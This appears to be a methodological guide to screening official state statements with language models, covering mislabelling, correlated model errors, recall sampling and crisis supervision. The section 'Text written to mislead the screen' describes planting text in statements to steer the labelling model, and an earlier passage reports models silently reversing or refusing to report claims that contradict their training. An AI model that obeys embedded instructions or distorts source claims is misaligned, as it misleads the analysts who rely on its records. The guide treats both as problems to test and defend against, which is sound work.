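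The instructions may have encouraged the models to read too much into the editorial. They told the model that it was an expert on propaganda and that the editorial contained a specific political goal or ideological message, which it was to uncover. A model given those instructions will produce a hidden purpose whether or not the text has one, easily drawing it from stock commentary about the country. An instruction to find the "veiled threat" in a statement would probably have the same effect, so a screening prompt should ask whether the statement contains a veiled threat and allow the answer "none".

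The models also missed meaning that depended on events outside the editorial. Human readers thought the anniversary piece about Kim Jong Il was partly about Kim Jong Un, who had taken a new title at the party congress that year. The institute's specialists noticed that a May editorial promoted the "Juche ideology" instead of "Kimilsungism–Kimjongilism", the name in the party's charter. Only someone who knew the usual wording would notice the difference.

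An analyst can spot an over-reading by looking for a purpose, a motive or a strong adjective in the model's answer and checking whether any sentence in the statement supports it. The quotation check described earlier won't catch this kind of error.

### Adopting the speaker's framing, or correcting it

Choi and Kim also found that models repeated ideological language uncritically. Claude 3.7 often carried emotional phrases from editorials about the leader into its own summaries. Models tend to reuse the words of a text they summarize, and governments word official texts to make themselves look reasonable. Suppose a defence ministry describes a move of missile launchers as "a defensive measure forced on us by enemy provocation". A model that adopts this framing may record the announcement as defensive and send it to the routine queue.

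A model can present the speaker's view as fact, particularly when screening statements that Horovitz and Smetana class as blame deflection. The model should record that the speaker made the claim, and separately record the step that the claim is used to justify. Words such as "provocation", "forced" or "so-called", used without quotation marks or an attribution such as "the ministry said", are the sign that the model has presented the speaker's view as fact.

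Models can also make the opposite mistake and alter what a speaker said because it conflicts with what they learned in training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their main claim. One version made a claim that models generally accept, and the other contradicted it. When models summarized both versions, every model reported the contradicting claims less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The largest gap was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully reported 66.7 per cent of the contradicting documents.

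On health, science and social bias, Claude's failures were mostly refusals, which an analyst would notice. An open model, Tulu 3, more often reversed a document's claim without saying so. After one stage of its training, it did this for 46.9 per cent of the documents that conflicted with its beliefs on those subjects.

The effect was much smaller for political opinions, historical judgements and open scientific questions. When told directly to summarize, every model reported at least 86.6 per cent of this material faithfully, probably because the models had no firm belief to defend. But when the researchers told Claude to reason first, its rate fell to 30.7 per cent, often because it treated the document as satire or a thought experiment. This is a reason to test a screen with and without written reasoning rather than assume that reasoning helps.

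Official statements contain factual claims as well as opinions, and a model should report those claims without correcting them. An analyst needs to know that Putin accused Ukraine of planning to set off a dirty bomb, whether or not the accusation was true. The model's record is wrong if it omits the accusation or adds a word such as "falsely" that isn't in the transcript.

### Lurid threats and dry doctrine

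A model asked how grave a statement sounds has only the words to judge by, and they mostly don't show how much authority the speaker has or whether he is saying anything new. It may rate a former president's warning of nuclear apocalypse as graver than a ministry's new doctrine that drops the word "only" from its published conditions for nuclear use, though the ministry's change could matter far more. The new doctrine contains no alarming words, and without the old version for comparison it looks like any other official document.

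Choi and Kim's results contain a hint of this problem. EXAONE gave too much weight to grand words such as "great", "absolute" and "historic", which are ordinary in North Korean editorials, and wrote vague or unfounded summaries around them. But EXAONE was small even by 2025 standards, and Choi and Kim did not ask any model to rank texts by importance.

The model may be ranking statements by their tone if the same few colourful speakers keep filling the top of the queue, or if its reasons cite a statement's tone rather than its condition, its author or a change from earlier wording. One test is to remove the adjectives, leaving the condition and consequence unchanged, and run the statement again. If it drops several places, the model was probably responding to the adjectives.

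### Another state's strategic logic

Stulberg and De Spiegeleire see mirror imaging, the assumption that others think as we do, in Western analysts. It may also affect a model, since much of the writing on strategy in its training data is commentary by outsiders. The model might classify a deliberately vague warning as a sign of indecision, for instance. The error is hard to see because the classification will seem sensible to an analyst who shares the assumption.

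Two studies from 2026 appear relevant to this question. In one, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The models often reasoned about deception. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced the level of violence.

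These models wouldn't necessarily exaggerate threats when labelling statements. Payne gave them a country to lead and a contest to win, which is quite different from applying written definitions to someone else's words. The forecasts are closest to a reading task, but the opponent was always another model or a copy of the same one. Good forecasts in these games would therefore show that models can predict models, but they wouldn't show that models understand the governments in Moscow or Pyongyang.

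Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, written by specialists in international relations. Each model recommended a course of action from a fixed list. The researchers put different real states in the same situation and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States.

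Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias. States have different nuclear policies, and some threaten early use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller check that let models propose their own actions, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The benchmark includes no answer key or human answers to compare with the models' answers, so it can't show whether the models were right to treat North Korea differently. It also tests advice on what a state should do, and a model could give poor advice yet accurately record what a state has said.

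The benchmark suggests a useful test for a screen, which is to attribute the same passage to officials of equal rank in several countries and compare the records. The condition, consequence and demand should stay the same, because the words are the same. The urgency might reasonably change, since a phrase that is routine for one government may be unprecedented for another. If the model finds a demand only when the speaker is North Korean, it is inferring the demand from the country's reputation.

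### Weaker languages

A model can misread a statement in another language and still explain it in fluent English, so an analyst who doesn't know the original language has no warning of the mistake. An earlier study of Latvian by the NATO centre where Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues did their research found that models often labelled organisations such as NATO as places rather than actors. A screen that made this mistake might record a warning to NATO as one that named nobody.

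The centre's 2026 tests measured sentiment, which is whether a text as a whole is positive, negative or neutral, as well as stance for or against the named countries and NATO. Seven trained people labelled the texts, three for each language, and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. These are the best F1 scores for each language, all from the small fine-tuned models, with their margins of error:

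| Language | Stance | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.703 ± 0.132 |
| Lithuanian | 0.717 ± 0.046 | 0.787 ± 0.098 |
| Russian | 0.695 ± 0.138 | 0.676 ± 0.040 |

Russian had the lowest score on both tasks, though the margins overlap. Lithuanian had the highest score for sentiment, despite having far fewer speakers than Russian or English. A team therefore has to test each language on the task it cares about, because it can't tell which languages a model handles poorly from how many people speak them.

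The centre's warnings are stronger than its scores support. It puts the gap between English and Russian at up to 9 percentage points, but the best scores in the two languages differ by 6.5 points for stance and 2.7 for sentiment. It also imagines a military exercise in which a monitoring team misses 520 of 1,200 hostile Russian posts because of the gap. A 9-point gap would account for about 108 of them. The results are a reason to test current models on official Russian statements, but they don't show how those models would score.

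Choosing a model made for the language may not help. In Choi and Kim's study, the model specialised in Korean, EXAONE, had the lowest accuracy, though it was probably also by far the smallest. If a model's label changes when it reads a translation instead of the original, someone who knows the language should read the statement, because the model could have mislabelled either version.

### Labels that change with the instructions

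Small changes to the instructions can change a model's answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which changing the spacing, capital letters or punctuation made a difference. Models may also give different answers to the same text. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

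Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows a good deal of randomness and shuffled the options on every run, so labelling under fixed rules may well be more consistent. But consistent answers aren't necessarily sound. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, though only in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

Larger changes in labels come from rules that suit one project and not another. *How Diplomacy Reshapes Online Discourse* uses a model to sort Reddit posts, with instructions to choose "diplomacy" over "threat" when a state only criticizes or warns another, and "neutral" when diplomacy and threat are equally present. Those rules may be sensible for studying how people discuss North Korea online. But if a team borrowed them to screen official statements, a model that followed them correctly would label Putin's warning at the February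 2022 news conference as diplomacy, and could label a speech that combined a nuclear warning with an offer of talks as neutral.

A new version of a model can also change the labels, and so can a new way of measuring them. *Lie to Me* rated 74.8 per cent of the explanations from the model DeepSeek-R1 as faithful, whereas an earlier study had found 39 per cent. It attributes the gap to differences in the hints, the model version and the criteria for judging the answers, so the effect of the version alone is unknown. If the number of flags jumps overnight without any matching event in the news, the change may come from the software. A team can check by rerunning last week's statements and comparing the new labels with the old ones, provided that it saved both the statements and the labels, along with the exact instructions and model version.

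### When several models agree

Asking several models for a label works less well than asking several experts for an opinion, because the models have learned from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two large collections of test results. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one collection and 60 per cent in the other, at least roughly double the baseline rate. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, so using two of the best doesn't solve the problem.

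Shared errors can make voting much less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but on some of these it was outvoted. The questions themselves cause some of the shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts its measure for how strongly each wrong answer attracts models in general, because even models that have little in common will choose a tempting one.

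Those tests used multiple-choice questions. Many screening decisions have only two answers, flag or discard, so two models that are both wrong about a statement must agree. The benefit of a second model depends on whether the two miss the same statements. Suppose each model misses 20 of 100 relevant statements, and the screen flags anything that either model flags. If their errors were independent, the screen would miss only about four statements (0.20 × 0.20 × 100), and recall would be 96 per cent. If they missed the same 20, recall would be 80 per cent, no better than with one model.

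A model screening official statements can make plausible mistakes, such as labelling every use of "all the means available" as coercive. Grades that one model gives another also need caution. In Choi and Kim's study, OpenAI made both the grader and the model with the best accuracy scores. That model may have earned its scores, but habits it shared with the grader could also have raised them.

Disagreement between models is useful because it means at least one is wrong or the statement is ambiguous. Agreement is less informative, especially when the statement contains a famous phrase or every model gives nearly the same reason. A different kind of check, such as a keyword list or a specialist's reading, is more likely than another model to find an error that the models share.

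### Text written to mislead the screen

A government that knows a rival uses software to sort its statements could put a warning in words that the screen usually misses, publish so many alarming but empty statements that the important one waits in the queue, or include text meant to influence the model rather than a human reader. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues warn that hostile actors may also concentrate on the languages in which detection is weakest, but they do not describe a case in which this happened.

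Governments have a reason not to hide their most serious threats, because an unnoticed threat can't deter anyone. They have more reason to hide preparations, or to publish a warning quietly so they can later claim to have given it. Flooding the model with hostile statements may be the most practical tactic because it needs no knowledge of the model. It would also be hard to distinguish from the ordinary rise in hostile language during a crisis.

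An analyst should be suspicious of a passage that makes no sense for the statement's apparent audience, or of wording that differs between outlets for no obvious reason. If minor speakers issue a burst of near-identical warnings, the analyst should also check what else their government published that day. The software should treat everything in a statement as material to label, never as an instruction to follow. Models sometimes follow instructions in the text they are labelling, so the keyword list should run separately, and the model should not be able to delete a statement or change the screening rules.

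## Testing the screen for false alarms and misses

Analysts see a screen's false alarms as they work, but the team has to search the unflagged statements to find the misses. When relevant statements are rare, this takes far more reading than most people would guess.

### One invented day

Suppose 10,000 official statements arrive in a day and 20 of them are relevant. The screen has a recall of 95 per cent, so it flags 19 of the 20. It also flags 2 per cent of the 9,980 irrelevant statements, or about 200.

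| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 200 | 219 |
| Discard pile | 1 | 9,780 | 9,781 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Precision is 19 out of 219, or about 9 per cent. The screen is still useful, because an analyst spending half a minute on each statement can read the 219 in under two hours, compared with 83 hours for the whole day's output. Reading 219 statements picked at random would turn up, on average, less than one of the 20 relevant ones. Precision is low mainly because relevant statements are so rare. Raising it to 50 per cent would mean cutting false alarms from 200 to 19, or one for every 525 irrelevant statements.

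The screen labels 9,799 of the 10,000 statements correctly (19 + 9,780), an accuracy of 98 per cent. A program that flagged nothing would score 99.8 per cent. If the screen missed ten relevant statements instead of one, its accuracy would fall only from 98.0 to 97.9 per cent. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing about misses from the accuracy a supplier quotes for a task like this.

### Reading the discard pile

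Studying the flagged statements more closely can't show a team whether the screen discarded relevant ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this by comparing two days with identical flagged statements. The discards are all irrelevant on one day and all relevant on the other. A test that uses only the labels of flagged statements gives the same result on both days, so it can't rule out that every discard is relevant.

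Suppose, then, that an expert reads 1,500 of the 9,781 discards, chosen at random. This takes her about twelve and a half hours, and she finds nothing relevant. Let p be the share of the pile that is relevant. The chance that one randomly chosen discard is irrelevant is 1 − p, so the chance that all 1,500 are irrelevant is about (1 − p)^1500. The team wants the largest p that could plausibly have produced this result, and the usual cut-off for "plausibly" is a 5 per cent chance:

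(1 − p)^1500 = 0.05

1500 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / 1500 = 0.002

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n clean readings, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Even a rate of 0.2 per cent amounts to about 20 of the 9,781 statements. The screen found 19, so the test, which took twelve hours of reading, shows only that recall is above 19 / (19 + 20), or about 49 per cent, although the true figure is 95 per cent.

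The rule of three slightly overstates how many statements the screen could have missed, because the expert has already cleared 15 per cent of the pile. The exact formula that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give for a pile of known size lowers the limit to 17 misses, which raises the guaranteed recall to 53 per cent. Caution is still justified, because a screen that had missed ten statements would produce a clean sample of 1,500 about one time in five.

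To show a recall of at least 90 per cent on this one day, the expert would have to rule out three or more misses. By the same formula, she would have to read about 6,200 discards, nearly two-thirds of the pile, without finding a miss. Reading them in a cleverer order would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that if the guarantee is to hold wherever the misses lie, the number of discards to be read grows in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses to be ruled out.

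Their worked example looks much easier. A filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences, and a reader checks 300 of the 70,000 discards and finds nothing relevant. A second sample, of 500 flagged sentences, contains 100 relevant ones. Together, the two samples show that recall is above 85 per cent. So few readings are enough because relevant sentences are common here, at around 6 per cent of the collection. On the invented day, after 300 readings that found nothing relevant, there could still be up to 98 misses, and recall could be as low as 16 per cent.

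All these bounds assume that the expert recognizes every relevant statement she reads. If she recognizes only 80 per cent of them, her 1,500 readings count as 1,200, and the guaranteed recall falls from 49 to about 44 per cent. She may do worse after reading a thousand dull communiqués. The team can measure how well she recognizes relevant statements by mixing a few dozen already known to be relevant into her batch and counting how many she marks.

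### What lawyers learned about sampling

Lawyers have faced the same problem for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search far more documents than its staff can read, and software helps decide which ones people see. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define the measures that lawyers use. These include recall, precision and elusion, which is the share of the unread documents that are relevant. On the invented day, elusion is 1 in 9,781, or 0.01 per cent. When relevant documents are scarce, elusion can be low even for a poor program. A program that flagged nothing on that day would have an elusion of only 0.2 per cent.

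Some early legal reviews used a standard sample of 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this "odd fixation" to a calculation that this many documents are enough to estimate elusion with 95 per cent confidence and a 2 per cent margin of error. But 2 per cent of the invented discard pile is 196 statements, nearly ten times the number of relevant statements in the whole day. If a sample of that size contains no relevant statements, the rule of three gives a tighter bound, but it still shows only that recall is at least 61 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

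*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and pundits have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can estimate recall. It also objects to describing a sample by its margin of error, because people then assume the margin applies to recall. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, a team needs about 385 relevant documents in its sample. If 20 in every 10,000 statements are relevant, a simple random sample would need more than 190,000 statements to include 385 relevant ones.

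Lawyers also found that repeated testing misleads. In a common form of legal review, people read documents in the order the software suggests, re-estimate recall after each batch, and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues show that this produces lower recall than the target on average, because the review can stop on an estimate that is too high by chance. In their simplest example, with a target of 50 per cent and a test sample of ten relevant documents, average recall at the stopping point is about 45 per cent.

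A team makes a similar mistake if it keeps rewriting its instructions to the model until the screen passes a test. Suppose a bad screen has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the team tries ten bad versions, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. Lewis and colleagues note that courts have sanctioned parties for failing to reach the recall or precision they had stated.

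### Pooling days

Combining many days gives a stronger result. Over 30 days like the invented one, the screen flags 570 of 600 relevant statements and discards 293,430 statements in all. An expert reads 200 random discards a day, which takes her about an hour and 40 minutes, for a total of 6,000. If she finds nothing relevant, then by the rule of three, at most 3 / 6,000 of the discards, or 0.05 per cent, are relevant. That is at most about 147 misses, so recall is above 570 / (570 + 147), or about 80 per cent.

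The screen has in fact missed 30 statements, and there is about a 46 per cent chance that her sample includes at least one of them. If she finds one, the bound falls to about 71 per cent. A team should work out such results beforehand so that it doesn't treat an ordinary miss as a disaster.

Pooling assumes that the screen, the coding rules and the sampling stay the same for all 30 days. It also produces an average, so a screen that caught every relevant statement on 29 quiet days but missed most of them on the worst day of a crisis could still have excellent pooled recall. If relevant statements surge during a crisis, the team can report those days separately, although it will have fewer readings to judge them by.

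### Reading the near misses first

The team can also read more of the statements that the model almost flagged, such as those that received a middling score or different labels on two runs. If misses cluster among these statements, the expert will find more of them per hour.

She still has to read some of the confident discards, because a veiled threat that the model completely misunderstood would be among them. Suppose 500 of the 9,781 discards are borderline. She reads all 500, plus a random 1,000 of the other 9,281. In the estimate, each miss among the borderline discards counts once, and each miss among the rest counts about nine times because she read only about one in nine of them.

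This method finds faults faster but gives a weaker guarantee. If the 1,000 confident discards are all clean, the rule of three still allows up to 28 misses among the statements she didn't read, compared with 20 when she spread all 1,500 readings evenly. The near misses are most useful for learning which kinds of statement the model misclassifies, but the figure the team reports is best taken from the random sample.

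### Planting known signals

A third method is to insert statements known to be relevant into the incoming stream without telling the analysts which they are. If the screen flags 95 of 100 planted statements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 89 to 98 per cent. This is much narrower than any interval the team could get from the discard pile with the same effort, because every planted statement is relevant. On the invented day's figures, 100 real relevant statements would take five days to arrive.

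The interval is reliable only if the planted statements resemble real ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require relevant test items to be drawn as if at random from all relevant items, and they note that this excludes items found by reviewing only what the filter selected. A team that takes its planted statements from last year's flags is testing the screen on statements the screen has already caught. Statements the team writes itself are also risky, because people who know the coding rules tend to write threats that fit them. It is better to use statements found independently of the screen, such as those that specialists noticed in their own reading before the screen existed.

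The team can also use planted statements for stress tests. It takes a relevant statement and makes several versions, such as a paraphrase, a badly scanned copy and a version with spelling errors. It can then count the share of versions that the screen misses, or apply a stricter rule and count the statement as missed if the screen misses any version. If the team tests 300 statements and the screen catches every version, the miss rate under the stricter rule is below about 1.2 per cent, with 97.5 per cent confidence. This result covers only the kinds of change the team made, so it wouldn't show how the screen handles irony if none of the versions were ironic.

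Planted threats are dangerous in a crisis because someone might report one as real. The software should show analysts that a statement was planted as soon as they have dealt with it, and keep planted statements out of anything sent outside the screening team.

### Building a reference set

A reference set lets the team compare versions of a screen on the same statements and see which kinds of statement each version gets wrong. At least two experts should label every statement without seeing each other's labels or the model's. An expert who sees the model's label first may accept it, and the test will then partly compare the model with itself. The experts should settle their disagreements afterwards, but the team should keep the original labels so that it can measure the experts' agreement with kappa.

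High agreement between labellers doesn't show that their labels are right. Miehling, Dakota and Kübler (2025), in the *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Computational Linguistics*, studied comments on news videos about the war between Israel and Hamas. One expert labelled 5,147 passages and a second labelled 500 of the same passages, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86. They warn that this consistency does not guarantee accuracy when the language is polarized or coded. Official statements are often both, and two experts with the same training may misread a euphemism in the same way.

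The test set should include hard negatives, which are irrelevant statements that resemble relevant ones. Examples are a minister discussing a nuclear power station, a finance ministry calling a deficit limit a "red line", or an official warning of "grave consequences" from a drought. A weather bulletin is so easy to rule out that it would teach the team nothing. Each hard negative should be paired with a relevant statement, preferably with similar wording. A screen that flags both statements in a pair is probably reacting to vocabulary. The set should also include relevant statements that contain none of the usual words.

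Every language and type of speaker needs enough relevant statements of its own, because even a perfect score on a small group can't support a strong claim. If the screen catches all 29 relevant statements in Korean, the team can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 10 per cent of such statements. To show that it misses fewer than 5 per cent, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. To make that second claim for ten languages with 95 per cent confidence that all ten claims are true, it would have to catch 104 out of 104 in each language. The speakers should include minor officials and commentators as well as leaders.

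A set like this contains a far larger share of relevant statements than a normal day does, so the screen's precision on it will be higher than the precision analysts see. Suppose the set has 400 relevant and 600 irrelevant statements. The screen from the invented day would flag 380 of the relevant ones and 12 of the irrelevant ones, a precision of 97 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in use. Recall on the set is a better guide to recall in use, provided that the relevant statements in the set are as hard to identify as those that arrive in practice.

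### Why a chronology is not a complete list

Horovitz and Smetana's published chronology is an incomplete reference set because it is selective. A statement's absence from it does not prove that the screen was wrong to flag that statement.

Suppose officials make 40 relevant statements in a month and a chronology lists the 15 most notable. The screen flags 14 of those 15 but only 10 of the other 25. Its recall is 93 per cent measured against the chronology, but its true recall is 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. The ten correct flags missing from the chronology would also count as false alarms, so the test would overstate recall and understate precision. To learn how often relevant statements occur, the team needs a random sample of everything published.

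### Statements the model may remember

A model may flag a well-known statement, such as Putin's warning of 24 February 2022, because its training data included what others later wrote about it. Computer scientists call this data leakage, meaning that information about the answers reached the model before the test. It makes a screen perform better in tests on past crises than it will in a new one.

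The remedy is to test on statements published after the model's training data ends. Suppliers usually announce a cut-off date, but they may update a model without changing its name, so the test should use statements from well after that date. The team also has to keep the reference set private, because later models may train on any labels it publishes. When the team changes models, the new one usually has a later cut-off. Some of the test statements then fall before that date, and experts have to label new ones to replace them.

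Comparing a screen's results on statements from before and after the model's training cut-off gives a rough estimate of how much it relies on memorised text. If the screen catches 95 of 100 relevant statements from before the cut-off and 85 of 100 from after it, the gap is ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points. Memorisation could explain the gap, but so could a change in how officials phrase their warnings. The team can test for memorisation more directly by changing the names, places and dates in an old statement and running it again, though a famous phrase may still be enough to identify the original.

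Hindsight can bias experts as well as models. Someone labelling a statement from early 2022 knows that an invasion followed and may find a warning in it that they would have missed at the time. Labelling statements within a day or two of their release, before anyone knows what will happen, avoids this problem for both.

### When label errors distort a trend

Teams also use machine labels to count statements, for example to see whether threats are increasing. Errors in the labels often don't cancel out, even in large numbers, as the invented day shows. Suppose the number of relevant statements doubles from 20 to 40 while the screen's error rates stay the same. The screen now flags 38 relevant statements and 199 irrelevant ones, 237 in all, which is only 8 per cent more than before.

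The number of flags can also rise without any additional signals. If state media become more abusive without saying anything relevant, the screen might wrongly flag 3 per cent of irrelevant statements instead of 2. Flags would then rise from 219 to 318, an increase of 45 per cent.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated how labelling errors affect statistical results. When they estimated a relationship between variables using labels that were 90 per cent accurate, their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. Ignoring label errors is safe only if they are unrelated to what the researcher is comparing. That seems unlikely for official statements, where a model may handle one speaker or language much better than another. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026)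 found that cues of prestige and the surrounding context shifted models' labels too much, and too regularly, to count as random noise. Such errors can exaggerate or even reverse a trend.

Egami and colleagues' correction, design-based supervised learning, uses a random sample that experts have labelled. In its simplest form, every statement outside the sample keeps its machine label, written as 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. A statement in the sample gets a corrected value:

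corrected value = machine label + (expert label − machine label) / chance of being sampled

Suppose a model labels 600 of a month's 10,000 statements as conditional threats. Experts label a random 500, so each statement had a 5 per cent chance of being sampled and stands for 20. In the sample, the model marked 30 statements as threats. The experts reject 12 of these and find 4 threats that the model missed. A false alarm in the sample gets a corrected value of 1 − 20 = −19, and a missed threat gets 0 + 20 = 20. These values make no sense for a single statement, but their total does:

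600 − (12 × 20) + (4 × 20) = 440

The estimate is 440 threats, not 600, with a margin of error of about 156. The experts' labels alone, with 22 threats in 500 statements, give the same estimate here, but with a margin of about 180. The machine labels therefore make the estimate somewhat more precise, and they would help more if the model made fewer errors. In the full method, a second model first learns from the experts' labels to improve the machine labels. Researchers can then study how the corrected values vary with time, speaker or events.

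The method works even when the machine labels are badly biased, but only under certain conditions. Researchers must know each statement's chance of being sampled, and that chance can't be zero. Experts who check only the flagged statements break the second condition, because statements the screen discarded can never be sampled. The experts' labels must also be right. The sample must come from the period the team wants to measure, so a correction worked out in a quiet month can't correct the count for a crisis.

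Prediction-powered inference, a closely related method, also uses a small set of human labels to correct results based on many machine labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that the results can be more efficient if researchers keep the probability the model gave to each possible label instead of only the winning label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists ready-made R and Python packages for these corrections.

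### How often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They use the title phrase for any wrong conclusion that results from a researcher's choice of model, instructions or settings, whether or not the researcher meant to cheat.

The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets in published social science, including identifying stance in tweets and ideology in party manifestos. Eighteen models labelled the texts using several sets of instructions for each task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contained more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran every comparison with human labels and then with machine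 labels to see whether the conclusion changed.

For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the machine labels produced a difference in 26 per cent of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, the machine labels missed it in 32 per cent of cases and reversed it in another 4 per cent. The overall risk gives equal weight to the two situations:

(26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31 per cent

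The smallest models had a risk of about 50 per cent, close to the 53 per cent for labels assigned at random. The study's closing table of recommendations gives slightly lower figures, 27 per cent for large models and 47 per cent for small ones, with no explanation for the difference.

Accurate labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. On one task, some labels had an F1 score of 93 per cent and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Results close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable. High agreement among the human coders didn't predict a lower risk, but Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which coders disagreed, so their study tests this only weakly.

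A researcher could easily have manipulated the results on purpose by choosing among the 18 models and the various prompts. Such choices could have produced a false difference in 94 per cent of the cases where none existed, hidden a real one in 98 per cent, and reversed a real one in 68 per cent. With only the seven best models, false differences were still possible in about 70 per cent of cases. Someone who wanted to show that a government's threats were rising could probably find a model and a prompt that gave that result.

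Human labels helped more than better prompts. When the researchers used 100 randomly chosen human labels and no machine labels, they found a false difference in about 10 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 38 per cent for uncorrected machine labels. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk fell to about 20 per cent. Statistical corrections, including design-based supervised learning, also reduced false findings, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

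The exact percentages probably don't apply to current models. The study used GPT-4o and open models from about the same time, allowed them only very short answers, and treated the human labels as free of error. Its tasks didn't involve crisis statements. The larger lesson still seems sound, because it depends on errors being uneven across groups, and greater accuracy reduces that unevenness but doesn't prevent it. RuBase's claim that Russian red line statements follow Western actions relies on this kind of comparison, so readers would need to know whether it holds with a different model or prompt. The study is less relevant to finding one important statement in a day's output, which doesn't depend on a significance test.

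### A standard set before the test

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers record their choice of models, instructions and tests before they see any results. A screening team needs to do the same. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees all hold only if the team fixes both the screen and the rules of the test before anyone looks at the test labels. The team may experiment freely on other statements beforehand.

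For a screen like the one in the invented example, the written standard could look like this.

| Test | The screen passes if |
|---|---|
| 6,000 random discards over 30 days | Recall is above 70 per cent with 95 per cent confidence |
| 100 planted signals | It flags at least 90 |
| Reference set, 100 relevant statements in each language | It flags at least 90 in every language |
| Workload | It flags no more than 250 statements a day on average |
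| Explicit nuclear threats by anyone with launch authority | It misses none in any test |

The 70 per cent requirement applies to the lowest recall that is plausible given the evidence, so it is set well below the 95 per cent that the screen should catch. With 570 relevant statements flagged, the screen passes the first test if the expert finds no more than one miss. A screen that really catches 95 per cent would pass about seven times in eight, while one that catches only 60 per cent would pass less than one time in a hundred. If the team required 90 per cent from the same 6,000 readings, the screen would fail even if the expert found no misses.

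The thresholds depend on what analysts would otherwise do. If they would otherwise use a keyword list, the team should run the list on the same statements and require the screen to miss fewer. Analysts who will have to rely on the screen to discard statements correctly should help set the thresholds, because the developers have an interest in the screen passing.

If the screen fails, the team can use the misses to improve the instructions. It then has to test the new version on statements that nobody used to make the changes. Otherwise, the screen might pass only because the team had added the missed phrases to the instructions.

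## Supervising the screen during a crisis

A screen that passed its tests in an ordinary month can still fail in a crisis, when officials use new phrases, the volume of statements rises, and tired people check less. Supervision needs at least three people, and each should know beforehand what to do when something goes wrong.

### Who does what

The first analyst reads the flagged statements. The software should show her the passage, the surrounding text, the speaker and the date, but hide the model's label until she has recorded her own. If the two labels differ, she writes down why. This takes longer than skimming. If she needs a minute for each statement instead of half a minute, the 219 flags from the normal day described earlier would take her about 3 hours 40 minutes.

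The analyst still knows that the screen flagged everything in her queue. On quiet days the team can hide this too, by mixing in statements the screen discarded that someone has to read anyway. The team should stop doing this in a crisis, because it would delay urgent statements.

The second analyst reads a random sample of the discard pile every day, 200 statements in the earlier example. If she finds a relevant one, she sends it to the first analyst at once, then searches the rest of the pile for the same phrase and the same speaker. Moving her to the flagged statements when the queue grows would end the only regular check for misses when misses matter most. The two analysts should swap jobs every few days, because anyone who reads discards for a week will start to skim.

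One named person on each shift may change the threshold, edit the model's instructions or stop the screen. This should be someone who is responsible for what analysts miss, not a developer who wants the software to do well. Anyone on the team may ask for a stop. The manager logs every change with the time and the reason, because the recall measured before a change no longer applies after it.

### Why people stop checking

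Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes using terms from human factors research. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when an analyst accepts a wrong "routine" label. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine did not point out, which a team risks every day if it never checks the statements the machine discarded.

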